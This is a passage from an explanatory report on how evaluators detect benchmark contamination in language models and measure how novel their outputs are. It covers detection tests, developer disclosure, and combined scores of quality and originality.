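The comparison cancels out the spillover. In the MuSR example, s is about 20 points and d is about zero. For exact copies of MBPP problems, s is 2.4 points and d is 14.2, so comparing the groups would have revealed most of the effect. Stratification may therefore work fairly well for verbatim copies and poorly for semantic duplicates, whose benefits seem to spread more widely.

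If the groups aren't equally difficult, the difference in their scores partly reflects difficulty. Problems with duplicates tend to be easier in CodeForces, so stratification could overstate the effect of duplicates there even while it misses the spillover, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Missing the spillover s matters less if the evaluator only wants to measure recall, because a model that solves a new mystery after practising on others has generalized. The evaluator can then use the difference d to estimate how much the model depends on duplicates of the item being tested. An evaluator who wants to forecast performance on other kinds of reasoning also needs to know s, because practice on MuSR may have raised the MuSR score without making the model much better at anything else.

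Comparing scores on original questions and paraphrases has a similar limitation, because training on semantic duplicates can raise both scores and the comparison would not detect that shared gain. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applied this method to 74 models deliberately trained with known amounts of contamination. Leaked test items raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 percentage points more than on the paraphrases. Among 47 public models, rankings based on paraphrases almost exactly matched the ordinary rankings, with a correlation of 0.997. This is good evidence that memorized wording rarely changes how models rank.

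Watching for a sudden rise during training may not help either. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports finding material from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in the model's training data. The model's GPQA score had risen gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data entered training. Over the same period, its scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The GPQA gain therefore looked ordinary, and the curve can't show how much of it came from the leaked material.

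A score can be misleading even if it stays stable when near-duplicates are removed. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a widely used collection of brain scans, or 28.8%, had a near-identical image in the training data. They trained nine kinds of image classifier and scored each with and without those 460 images. Removing the images raised average accuracy by about 0.9 points, and the best classifier scored 95.0% either way.

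The remaining images were still not independent of the training data. The researchers could trace 201 test images to an earlier collection that identified the patients, and 95.5% of these came from a patient who also had another scan in the training data. Scans with and without tumours also came from different sources, so a program given only properties such as file size and image dimensions could tell them apart with 95.9% accuracy.

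Vangala and colleagues do not claim that the shared patients explain the stable score. The duplicated scans may have been harder to classify, or the classifiers may not have memorized individual images. But removing the duplicates could not make the test fair, because the remaining images still shared patients and sources with the training data.

The protein study has a milder form of the same problem. Škrinjar and colleagues found that most successes on unfamiliar structures involved ligands with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, including molecules that many different proteins use. The combination of ligand and pocket was new, but the programs had trained on many similar ligands. When the researchers removed such ligands, accuracy fell more steadily as similarity decreased.

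To detect spillover, an evaluator needs a comparison that the duplicates did not affect. The most direct one is a second model trained without any of them, as in the MuSR experiment. When retraining is too expensive, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark from the same field, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. If the main score rises and the related score does not, the gain is probably shallow. A rise in both is harder to interpret, as the MBPP result shows, because HumanEval is similar enough to benefit from the same training. However, a less similar benchmark might miss a real improvement in programming.

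## What can be found out when the training data are secret?

Most of the measurements described so far require the training corpus, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how far an answer lies from the training data, and web text is an unreliable substitute. Researchers have therefore designed tests that rely only on a model's behaviour.

Most of these tests are meant to detect whether the model trained on the test items, while a novelty measure is meant to show how far the model's answer lies from anything it trained on. The two can disagree. If a model had trained on the temperature problem, a perfect contamination test would flag it, even if the model then wrote a program unlike anything in the corpus. A test that depends on exact wording would miss the share-price version, even if the model had lightly adapted its solution.

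| Test | What the evaluator compares | Access needed | Effect of a reworded copy in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probability of a text's least expected tokens with a threshold | Token probabilities | Uncertain |
| Order test | The probability of the published order with that of shuffled orders | Token probabilities | None |
| New or rewritten items | Scores on the published items and on the new ones | Answers | Detectable if the benefit does not extend to the new items |
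| Tasks written after the training cutoff | Scores on older and newer tasks | Answers and the cutoff date | As above, but newer tasks may themselves resemble training items |

### Is the text too predictable?

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Training on a text usually makes its tokens more probable to the model. The best-known method for language models, Min-K% Prob, comes from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It considers only the least probable tokens, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect. The evaluator records the probability of each token given the ones before it, keeps the lowest k%, and averages their logarithms:

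Min-K% Prob = average of log p(token | preceding tokens) over the k% least probable tokens

Shi and colleagues set k to 20. In an invented ten-token text, the two least probable tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, so the score is (−3.91 − 3.00)/2, or about −3.45. If training on the text had raised those probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, the score would be about −1.06. A score above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the model trained on the text.

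They tested the method on Wikipedia articles about events, using articles from before 2017 as training data and articles created after the start of 2023 as unseen text. The average AUC was 0.72, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5.

However, the two groups of articles also differ in date. An older model would assign low probability to names and events from 2023 whether or not the method can detect training. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such methods on models trained on the Pile and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute this to training on a huge dataset with few passes through it, and to a fuzzy boundary between training text and other text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large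 Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that an unseen text may overlap heavily with the training data, while a reworded training text no longer matches the original.

In the 2023 experiment, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.71 on paraphrased articles. This apparent robustness to rewording may have come from detecting the articles' subjects or dates, which paraphrasing does not change. Duan and colleagues' finding that membership inference is highly sensitive to small changes in a text supports this explanation.

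False alarms are also likely for ordinary benchmark questions. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text made up of common words as training data. The GSM8K problem about the car is written in common words.

Later assessments are less favourable than the first one. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that these signals may become much less informative at pre-training scale. In November 2026, *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues) reported an AUC of only 0.60 for Min-K% Prob across 11 open models, even though the task was to classify whole datasets rather than single texts. Commercial services for leading models also reveal few or no token probabilities, so outsiders often cannot calculate the score.

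### Does the model prefer the published order?

A benchmark is usually a file of items in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than another. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Divide the benchmark into blocks of consecutive items, for example 50 blocks of 20.
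2. Calculate the log-probability that the model assigns to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the block many times and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the value for the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is greater than zero.

If the published order is arbitrary, the evaluator can control the rate of false alarms, a guarantee that Min-K% Prob lacks. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the test should wrongly flag about 5% of uncontaminated benchmarks.

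To see how much contamination the test could detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It became reliable at about four copies, and for the sets that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were around 10⁻¹¹ or smaller. They then tested several public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

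The order is not always arbitrary. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files had a meaningful order or some other feature that would cause false alarms. The test also detects only verbatim copies that keep the published order. Neither a forum post about one item nor thousands of reworded items in random order would affect the result. A negative result is therefore no evidence against the kind of duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

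*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* applies the same idea within multiple-choice questions. The evaluator rearranges the answer options and checks whether the model assigns one arrangement a far higher probability than the rest. This method can work even if the items were separated in the training data.

The creators of a benchmark can also mark its test set in advance so that they can later detect whether a model trained on it. *DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, mixes specially marked items into a test set and pairs each kind of mark with a randomly chosen answer. A model that trained on the set may learn the pairs, while any other model can match them only by chance. With eight kinds of mark and four possible answers for each, a model that had not trained on the set would match all eight with a probability of (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. The random pairing lets users calculate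 the false-alarm rate exactly, and the test needs only the model's answers. But it works only for benchmarks prepared this way, and a developer who rewrote the items might remove the marks.

### Do examples help or interfere?

A more recent approach is to give the model other items from the same dataset before the text it has to predict. If the dataset is unfamiliar, these examples show the model what kind of text to expect and usually improve its predictions. If the model has already trained on the dataset, they add little and can interfere with what it memorized.

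Lau and colleagues adapted this approach for services that return only text. They have the model predict selected tokens of a document twice, with and without the examples, and count the predictions that change:

contamination score = predictions the examples made wrong / all predictions they made right or wrong

In a patent text from one model's training data, the examples turned 11 correct predictions wrong and 2 wrong predictions right. The score is the share of changed predictions that became wrong, here 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, 1 prediction became wrong and 10 became right, for a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of predictions change, so the method concentrates on tokens that the document shares with the examples. It needs at most 3,200 requests to test 16 tokens from each of 100 documents. On the 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from later ones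 with an AUC of 0.95.

The method did much worse on commercial models. It requires a model to continue a document from a given point, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as assistants and produced the expected token in only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored close to datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues also point out that the method will have more trouble as models improve, because the examples can change few predictions when a model already predicts nearly every token correctly.

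Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three detection methods under realistic conditions, mostly on models with known training data. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, counting inconclusive results as failures. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak signals from a whole dataset and compares them with signals from a dataset the model was not trained on. It wrongly indicated that the open model OLMo 2 had been trained on parts of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, probably because the comparison items differed in difficulty or style.

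Another method, CoDeC, measures how examples affect the model's confidence. It could not reliably separate the training and test portions of GSM8K, although OLMo 2 had trained only on the training portion. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to prove that a developer trained on the test itself. It matters less to an evaluator who is concerned about near-duplicates, since a high score at least suggests that the model trained on something similar. But the score describes a whole dataset, so it cannot identify which items have a close match.

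Song and colleagues proposed an audit that requires only a model's answers. Several copies of the model each delete part of a question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answers from their combined output. In the control, a single copy passes on the question as completely as it can. Several models scored higher with the damaged questions than in the control. Song and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scattered clues had reactivated memories of the benchmark.

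This evidence is weak. Different copies may delete different parts of a question, so together they can contain nearly all of it, along with several helpful rewordings. Song and colleagues expect contaminated models to correct more of their errors as the number of copies grows, but more copies may also cover more of the question, which would have the same effect. They used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

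### How easily can a developer hide contamination?

These tests are even harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models by training them on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science problems. They then measured how well ten detectors could tell the two halves apart.

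The first experiment turned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into a reasoning model by training it on worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average accuracy was 38.4% after training on other problems alone and 47.2% when the training data also included the test questions. The detectors could often identify the contamination at this stage. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.75, and LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 0.89.

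A short period of reinforcement learning on uncontaminated problems then reduced these figures to 0.61 and 0.80. Accuracy barely changed, at 45.6%. A model with the same reinforcement learning but no contamination scored 40.5%, so the contaminated model kept an advantage of about 5 points even though much of the evidence of contamination had disappeared. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a similar problem after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

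Wang, Li and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the model. When they removed clipping, the score of a detector based on the text's average probability fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, rather than to 0.61. Further ordinary training on clean solutions did not hide the contamination either, so the model had not simply forgotten the test questions.

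In the second experiment, they contaminated four finished reasoning models in a final training step. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks and the lowest and highest average AUC among the ten detectors.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC of the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 0.46–0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 0.49–0.63 |
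| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 0.47–0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 0.49–0.66 |

Most detectors did little better than guessing. Some benchmarks are very small (each AIME competition has 30 problems), so individual results are noisy, but the failure was consistent across models. The detectors had to work from the models' own answers, because an outside evaluator would not have the solutions used in training.

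After the contamination, the models' confidence rose by a similar amount on both halves of the questions. A detector that compares the halves misses a gain they share, just as comparing the two halves of MuSR missed the spillover. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the underlying knowledge and ways of reasoning instead of memorizing particular solutions. If so, the detectors missed the contamination partly because some of the gain was generalization, at least to similar questions. The higher score could still mislead anyone who took it as a measure of reasoning in general.

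### Comparing published items with new ones

An evaluator can also examine the scores directly. If a model does much better on published items than on new ones of equal difficulty, its published score is a poor guide to its performance on new problems, whatever caused the gap. But new items are seldom exactly as difficult as the old ones. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this with reference models:

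1. Choose a second set of items that tests the same ability.
2. Score a group of reference models on both sets.
3. Fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the published set from its score on the second set.
4. Score the model under test on both sets.
5. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one.

excess = actual score on the published set − score predicted from the second set

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the second set and 72% on the published set, which is harder. Reference models that score 60% on the second set score about 37% on the published set, so the excess is 72 − 37 = 35 percentage points. Subtracting the model's two scores would have given 12. To check whether an excess could be due to chance, they repeat the calculation on random resamples of the items and the reference models.

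The choice of the second set determines which gains the test can detect. This set can be rewordings of the published items, new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same ability. For example, training Olmo 3 on rewritten murder mysteries also helped with MuSR mysteries that had no duplicates, but barely helped with TrueDetective. A comparison with new MuSR mysteries would have shown almost no excess, while a comparison with TrueDetective could have shown most of the gain.

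Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had contaminated themselves. Using new items of the same kind as the second set, it detected 98% of these models. Min-K% Prob detected 70%, even though they had tuned its threshold on uncontaminated items, and a real evaluator would not have such items. Among the public models of 2024, Mistral 7B scored about 8 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its results on new problems.

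Using a different benchmark for comparison can cause false alarms. Microsoft's Phi-2 had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K relative to MathQA. Models could write out their working on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA, which Dekoninck and colleagues suspect explains the gap. The method also measures each model only against the reference models, so if all the models gained equally from rewordings of a popular benchmark, none would show an excess.

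Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

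Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the leading models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues consider it more likely that the strongest models could solve such problems whether or not GSM8K was in their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A positive contamination test for such a model would be correct but would not show that its answers depended on recall.

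An easier way to make new items is to change the numbers in old ones. One GSM8K problem is about someone who writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week and asks for the number of pages in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. With 5 pages and 4 friends, it is 2,080. A model that recalled only the number 624 would fail the new version, but one that recalled the steps of the solution would pass, so such variants can expose only the first kind of recall. Zhang and colleagues add that these variants cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

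### Tasks from after the training cutoff

A task written after a model's training cutoff cannot itself be in the training data. Benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench therefore keep adding recent programming-contest problems, and an evaluator can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its cutoff. A drop in scores at the cutoff suggests contamination, provided the later problems are not harder. Comparing with models that have other cutoff dates helps check whether they are.

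Runs N' Poses showed with protein structures that a recent date does not guarantee a new problem. People who write exercises and contest problems also reuse ideas. The evaluator can search public sources for earlier versions, or use open problems with no published solution, but neither method rules out a near-duplicate in private training data.

The evaluator also has to know the model's training cutoff. As Lau and colleagues note, the cutoffs of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not public, so even problems from 2026 may not be new to these models. New items also stop being reliably new once they are published, and testing a commercial model means sending the items to its developer. Zhang and colleagues kept a few GSM1k problems out of the test in case the others leaked in this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that contamination detectors can find past contamination, but none can certify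 that a benchmark will stay clean.

### What could developers report?

A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by searching its own training data. Some 2026 technical reports, including *IronLLM* and the report on the German and English model, give the results of such searches. Oren and colleagues caution that a developer's filter may have bugs or cover only some benchmarks, and that outsiders have to trust the result.

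*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that an audit record what kind of contamination it looked for, what access it had, how the auditors calibrated the detector, how often it gives false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff. A developer could go further by computing novelty internally and publishing only the totals, which would not reveal the data. Part of such a report might look like this (all figures are invented):

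| Closest item in the training corpus | Share of test items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 4% | 92% |
| Semantic duplicate | 31% | 85% |
| No match found | 65% | 71% |

The overall score here is about 76%, but the model solved only 71% of the items without a known match. The 71% figure is the better estimate of its performance on new items, although the unmatched items may be harder than the rest, and training on the duplicates may have raised the score on them too. The report should also include how far the model's correct answers are from the closest training text. The search for that text would have to cover post-training data, which the study by Davydov and colleagues left out.

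Outsiders could check parts of such a report. They could run the benchmark and see whether the overall score matches the table. They could also send the developer a mixture of newly written items and disguised copies of well-known web pages, without saying which are which. If the search returned close matches for many of the new items, or missed most of the disguised copies, there would be little reason to trust its totals. Missed copies are weaker evidence than false matches, because the developer may never have used those pages.

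Independent tests can sometimes confirm what a developer reports. Meta disclosed that the training data for Llama 2 contained material from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Dekoninck and colleagues later found that the largest Llama 2 chat model scored 3.6 points higher on HellaSwag than they had predicted. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend that developers release more checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. In their first experiment, the version saved before reinforcement learning still showed clear signs of contamination. But a developer that wanted to hide contamination could withhold that version.

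None of these checks can establish that the developer searched all the training data. The search could omit a licensed collection of problems, or solutions that another model wrote, without affecting anything outsiders can measure. To rule that out, an independent auditor would need access to the data and the records of each training run. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace openness about where the training data came from.

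## Why must an output be good before its novelty counts?

A developer who reports how far a model's answers lie from its training data should treat wrong answers separately, because a wrong answer can easily be novel. Twelve words drawn at random from a dictionary would almost certainly share no five-word run with the web, so they would score 8 out of 8 on the Creativity Index. A model that wrote them would have copied nothing, but it would not have generalized either, since it solved no task. The standard definition of creativity requires usefulness, and researchers have included this requirement in scores for AI models, but they disagree about how to combine usefulness with originality.

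### Scoring originality and quality together

Padmakumar and colleagues combine the share of new n-grams in an output, which they call its originality, with a rating of its quality. Both run from 0 to 1, and the result is their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

They call this result "novelty", but "combined score" is clearer here because most other researchers use "novelty" to mean originality alone. Some made-up outputs show how the combined score differs from an ordinary average.

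| Output | Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A famous poem, copied | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unusual but mostly incoherent text | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Fairly original and fairly good text | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so unusual wording cannot make up for poor quality. With the ordinary average, the last two outputs score nearly the same, and random words get half the maximum score.

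GPT-4o rated quality using a five-point checklist for each task. In one problem, a diver has to stop goggles from fogging, and the available objects include an empty bottle of hand soap. One solution was to spread a thin layer of the soap on the lenses. It received one point out of five because the bottle was empty.

Such ratings are only a rough guide. Two doctoral students rated 50 examples from each task, and the model's ratings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 with the students' average ratings, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 between the two students.

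### What makes the combined score rise?

Padmakumar and colleagues tested four base models from the OLMo and Pythia families and one instruction-tuned OLMo model. Each model answered 250 prompts in each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry from instructions, and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. The researchers compared the outputs with the reference answers in each dataset.

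With 5-grams as the measure of originality, all four base models scored below the references on all three tasks. The models' quality was lower on every task, while their originality in stories and poems was mostly similar to that of the references or higher, so copying was not the main reason for the low scores. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the references as human writing, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so only the other two tasks can compare the models with people.

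The results for practical problems show what happened as the models improved.

| Source of the solutions | Quality | New 5-grams | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 0.28 | 51% | 0.31 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 52% | 0.43 |
| OLMo, 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.62 | 56% | 0.56 |
| References | 0.91 | 60% | 0.73 |

The combined score rose from 0.31 for the smaller base model to 0.43 for the larger one, while the share of new 5-grams hardly changed. The larger model reused about as many phrases from its training data but proposed more workable solutions. Someone who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the larger model depended less on its training data.

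In poetry, by contrast, the share of new 5-grams rose from 32% to 41% between the same two models, but quality stayed about the same and the combined score remained at 0.26. The combined score can stay flat because the researchers calculate it for each output before averaging. If one output is a copied masterpiece and another is gibberish, average originality and average quality are both 0.5, but the average combined score is 0. More originality therefore adds little to the combined score if it appears mainly in bad poems.

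Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) later repeated their analysis with a third family of models, OLMo-2, in a revised version of *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*. They found that only some base models score below human text. They attribute the gains from larger models and from post-training to better quality. Replacing OLMo-7B with the newer OLMo-2 of the same size also raised the score, but by increasing originality.

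The effect of sampling temperature shows why the quality rating is needed. These are the story results for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

| Temperature | Quality | New 5-grams | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 37% | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 48% | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.28 | 55% | 0.30 |

Originality rises with temperature throughout the table, so an evaluator who measured only n-grams would prefer a temperature of 2.0, at which the stories become incoherent. The combined score for stories peaks at about 1.0. For poetry it peaks at 1.5, and for practical problems it differs little between 0.75 and 1.0. Asking the tuned model for unusual wording, or forbidding it to reuse ideas from its earlier answers, had less effect than changing the temperature. Both methods slightly raised the combined score for stories and poems and lowered it for practical problems.

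### What do readers call creative?

A quality rating from a language model is a stand-in for human judgment. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues instead hired 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and half were written by language models, mostly OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers judged whether selected expressions, often a clause or a short sentence, made sense on their own, fit the passage, and were unusual or original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three criteria. The study collected 8,618 such judgments on 2,783 expressions.

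The researchers measured n-gram novelty with a score called perplexity. For each word, a program finds the longest run of words just before it that also appears in the training corpus, then calculates how likely the word is to follow that run in the corpus. Perplexity is high when these probabilities are low. A two-word expression whose words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 1/√(0.5 × 0.02), or 10.

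An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time, and a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty.

The writers found only about 7% of the selected expressions unusual or original, so most would have failed at any level of perplexity. The 91% figure is therefore weaker evidence against n-gram novelty than it seems, but it does show that n-gram novelty is a poor way to pick out individual creative phrases.

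In the study's examples, n-gram novelty did not always match quality. "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" is made of common word sequences, but one writer praised it as a vivid metaphor that foreshadows what follows. GPT-5's description of someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high for n-gram novelty but was judged not to fit the passage.

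The result about fit is probably the most useful for evaluators. In human writing, n-gram novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression suited its context. But each standard deviation of extra perplexity cut the odds of a good fit by about 16% in OLMo's writing and about 38% in OLMo-2's. High n-gram novelty in these models' text is therefore partly a sign of mistakes, and an evaluator who compared models with people on n-gram novelty alone would give the models credit for some of their errors.

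Ordinary readers' judgments correlated even less with automatic scores. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 441 ratings of 200 short stories from 115 people. Half the stories came from an internet writing forum and half from five recent language models. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity and at most 0.11 with their ratings of ten other qualities, such as originality and surprise.

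A correlation that low suggests that the index captures little of what readers notice, but the study could have missed a modest relationship. Each story had only about two ratings, and averaging so few leaves noise that weakens any correlation. Readers could also choose between English and Italian versions, and 91% were native Italian speakers, so many may have rated a translation. The index depends on exact wording and was presumably calculated from the English version.

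Saakyan and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link when they used the index to predict which of two passages expert writers would prefer. Each pair contained one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same famous author. As with the plot summaries, the index may simply have helped identify the human writing.

Tutone and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.3, rate the stories for creativity. It gave every machine-written story the maximum score of 5 and the human ones an average of 4.90. Readers gave the machine-written stories an average of 3.27 and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a combined score takes its quality rating from a language model that gives every machine-written text full marks, the score for those texts depends on originality alone and no longer penalizes bad writing. The evidence for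 such uniform ratings comes from one judge and one kind of text, and the checklist used by Padmakumar and colleagues did produce a wide range of ratings.

### Programs that work and differ from the obvious solution

Program code avoids much of this trouble, because an evaluator can run it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, built a benchmark of 1,859 programming problems on this basis. It has two parts:

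- In the Combo part, a language model merged code from different fields into one working program, then wrote a problem that the program solves.
- In the Explore part, a language model solved a problem, and the benchmark then banned the technique it had used. If it found another solution, the benchmark banned that technique too, and so on until it failed.

In one Explore problem, the model must find the largest number of hamburgers a cook can make with certain ingredients and a budget. The cost never falls as the number of hamburgers rises, so the usual method is binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Under the benchmark's rules, the model can't use binary search and must search some other way.

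For each solution, the score multiplies quality by novelty. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Novelty is the sum of two distances between the solution and a comparison program:

novelty = (1 − cosine similarity of the embeddings) + (1 − share of four-character strings in common)

Suppose the two programs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and share 60% of their distinct four-character strings. The novelty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The solution scores 0.5 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

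The Explore part compares a program with a solution written without the ban, and the Combo part averages the merged program's distances to the programs that went into it. Neither part takes its comparison programs from the training corpus. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues describe this as closer to Boden's psychological creativity than to the historical kind, because it measures how far a model can move from its default answer. But a model can also move away from its default, and so score high, by recalling a different known solution. For example, a model that is not allowed to use binary search can try the numbers one by one, which is also a textbook method.

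The novelty measure may also reflect a program's text more than its logic. Across 120 Combo problems, different models' solutions to the same problem had an average embedding distance of only 0.08. If distances are similar in the Explore part, where typical novelty scores are about 0.5 or 0.6, most of the score comes from the four-character strings. Renaming one variable or adding a short comment hardly changed the embedding distance, and the automatic ranking agreed fairly well with human experts' ranking (a correlation of 0.78). Still, two programs that use the same method could have quite different text.

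Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones passed more tests, but the novelty of their programs fell or levelled off. The product of correctness and novelty still rose, mainly because more programs were correct. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern "convergence-by-scaling" and suggest that larger models converge more strongly on the most common solutions.

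Comparing two other published results shows what a product can hide. Failed programs score zero, so dividing the average product by the pass rate gives the average novelty of the programs that passed. The last column of this table shows the result.

| Part and model | Pass rate | Novelty, all programs | Average product | Novelty, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 1.56 | 0.168 | 1.82 |
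| Combo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.4% | 1.64 | 0.509 | 1.40 |
| Explore, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 0.47 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| Explore, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.5% | 0.63 | 0.168 | 0.72 |

Gemini has the higher product in both parts. In the Explore part, its correct programs were also further from the comparison program than Qwen's. In the Combo part, Gemini's correct programs were closer than Qwen's, and it scored three times as high only because it solved four times as many problems. The product alone does not show this difference between the parts. The last column does not compare the two models fairly either, because they solved different sets of problems.

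### Filter, multiply or report both?

An evaluator can discard wrong answers and measure the novelty of the rest, as Davydov and colleagues did. The evaluator can also combine correctness and novelty into one number, by multiplying them or taking their harmonic mean, or report the two separately. Three hypothetical models illustrate what each choice reveals, with novelty measured as distance from the training data.

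| Model | Correct answers | Average novelty of correct answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The product gives A and B the same score, although B's correct answers are much closer to its training data. It also scores C twice as high as A, although their correct answers are equally far from the data. If C is a later version of A, the doubled score reflects real progress but provides no new evidence about recall. By contrast, filtering alone gives A and C the same score, even though C solves twice as many tasks.

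A single score for quality and novelty is useful for some purposes. A program that searches for better solutions needs one to decide which candidates to keep, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues designed their score with such programs in mind. Multiplying the two works well there because neither gibberish nor a plain copy can score highly. It also makes sense for someone choosing a writing tool who cares equally about fresh wording and good writing.

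For a test of capability, it is better to report the pass rate and the novelty of the correct answers as separate numbers. The filter still keeps nonsense out of the novelty figure, and readers can see which number changed. When comparing models, the evaluator should also calculate novelty on the problems that both models solved. Otherwise, a weak model's answers to a few easy problems are compared with a strong model's answers to both easy and hard ones.

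Stories and poems have no pass mark, so any cutoff for quality is partly arbitrary. Evaluators can instead plot originality against quality. Padmakumar and colleagues plot the averages for each method, but plotting individual outputs would also show whether the same outputs are both original and good.

Wrong answers should not disappear from the report, because some of them are the clearest evidence of recall. For example, a model that still answers 624 after an evaluator changes the numbers in the GSM8K letter problem has probably recalled the original. Both the filter and the product treat this answer like any other failure. A simple table of counts keeps it visible (figures invented, for 100 altered problems):

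| | Close match in the training data | No close match found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 |

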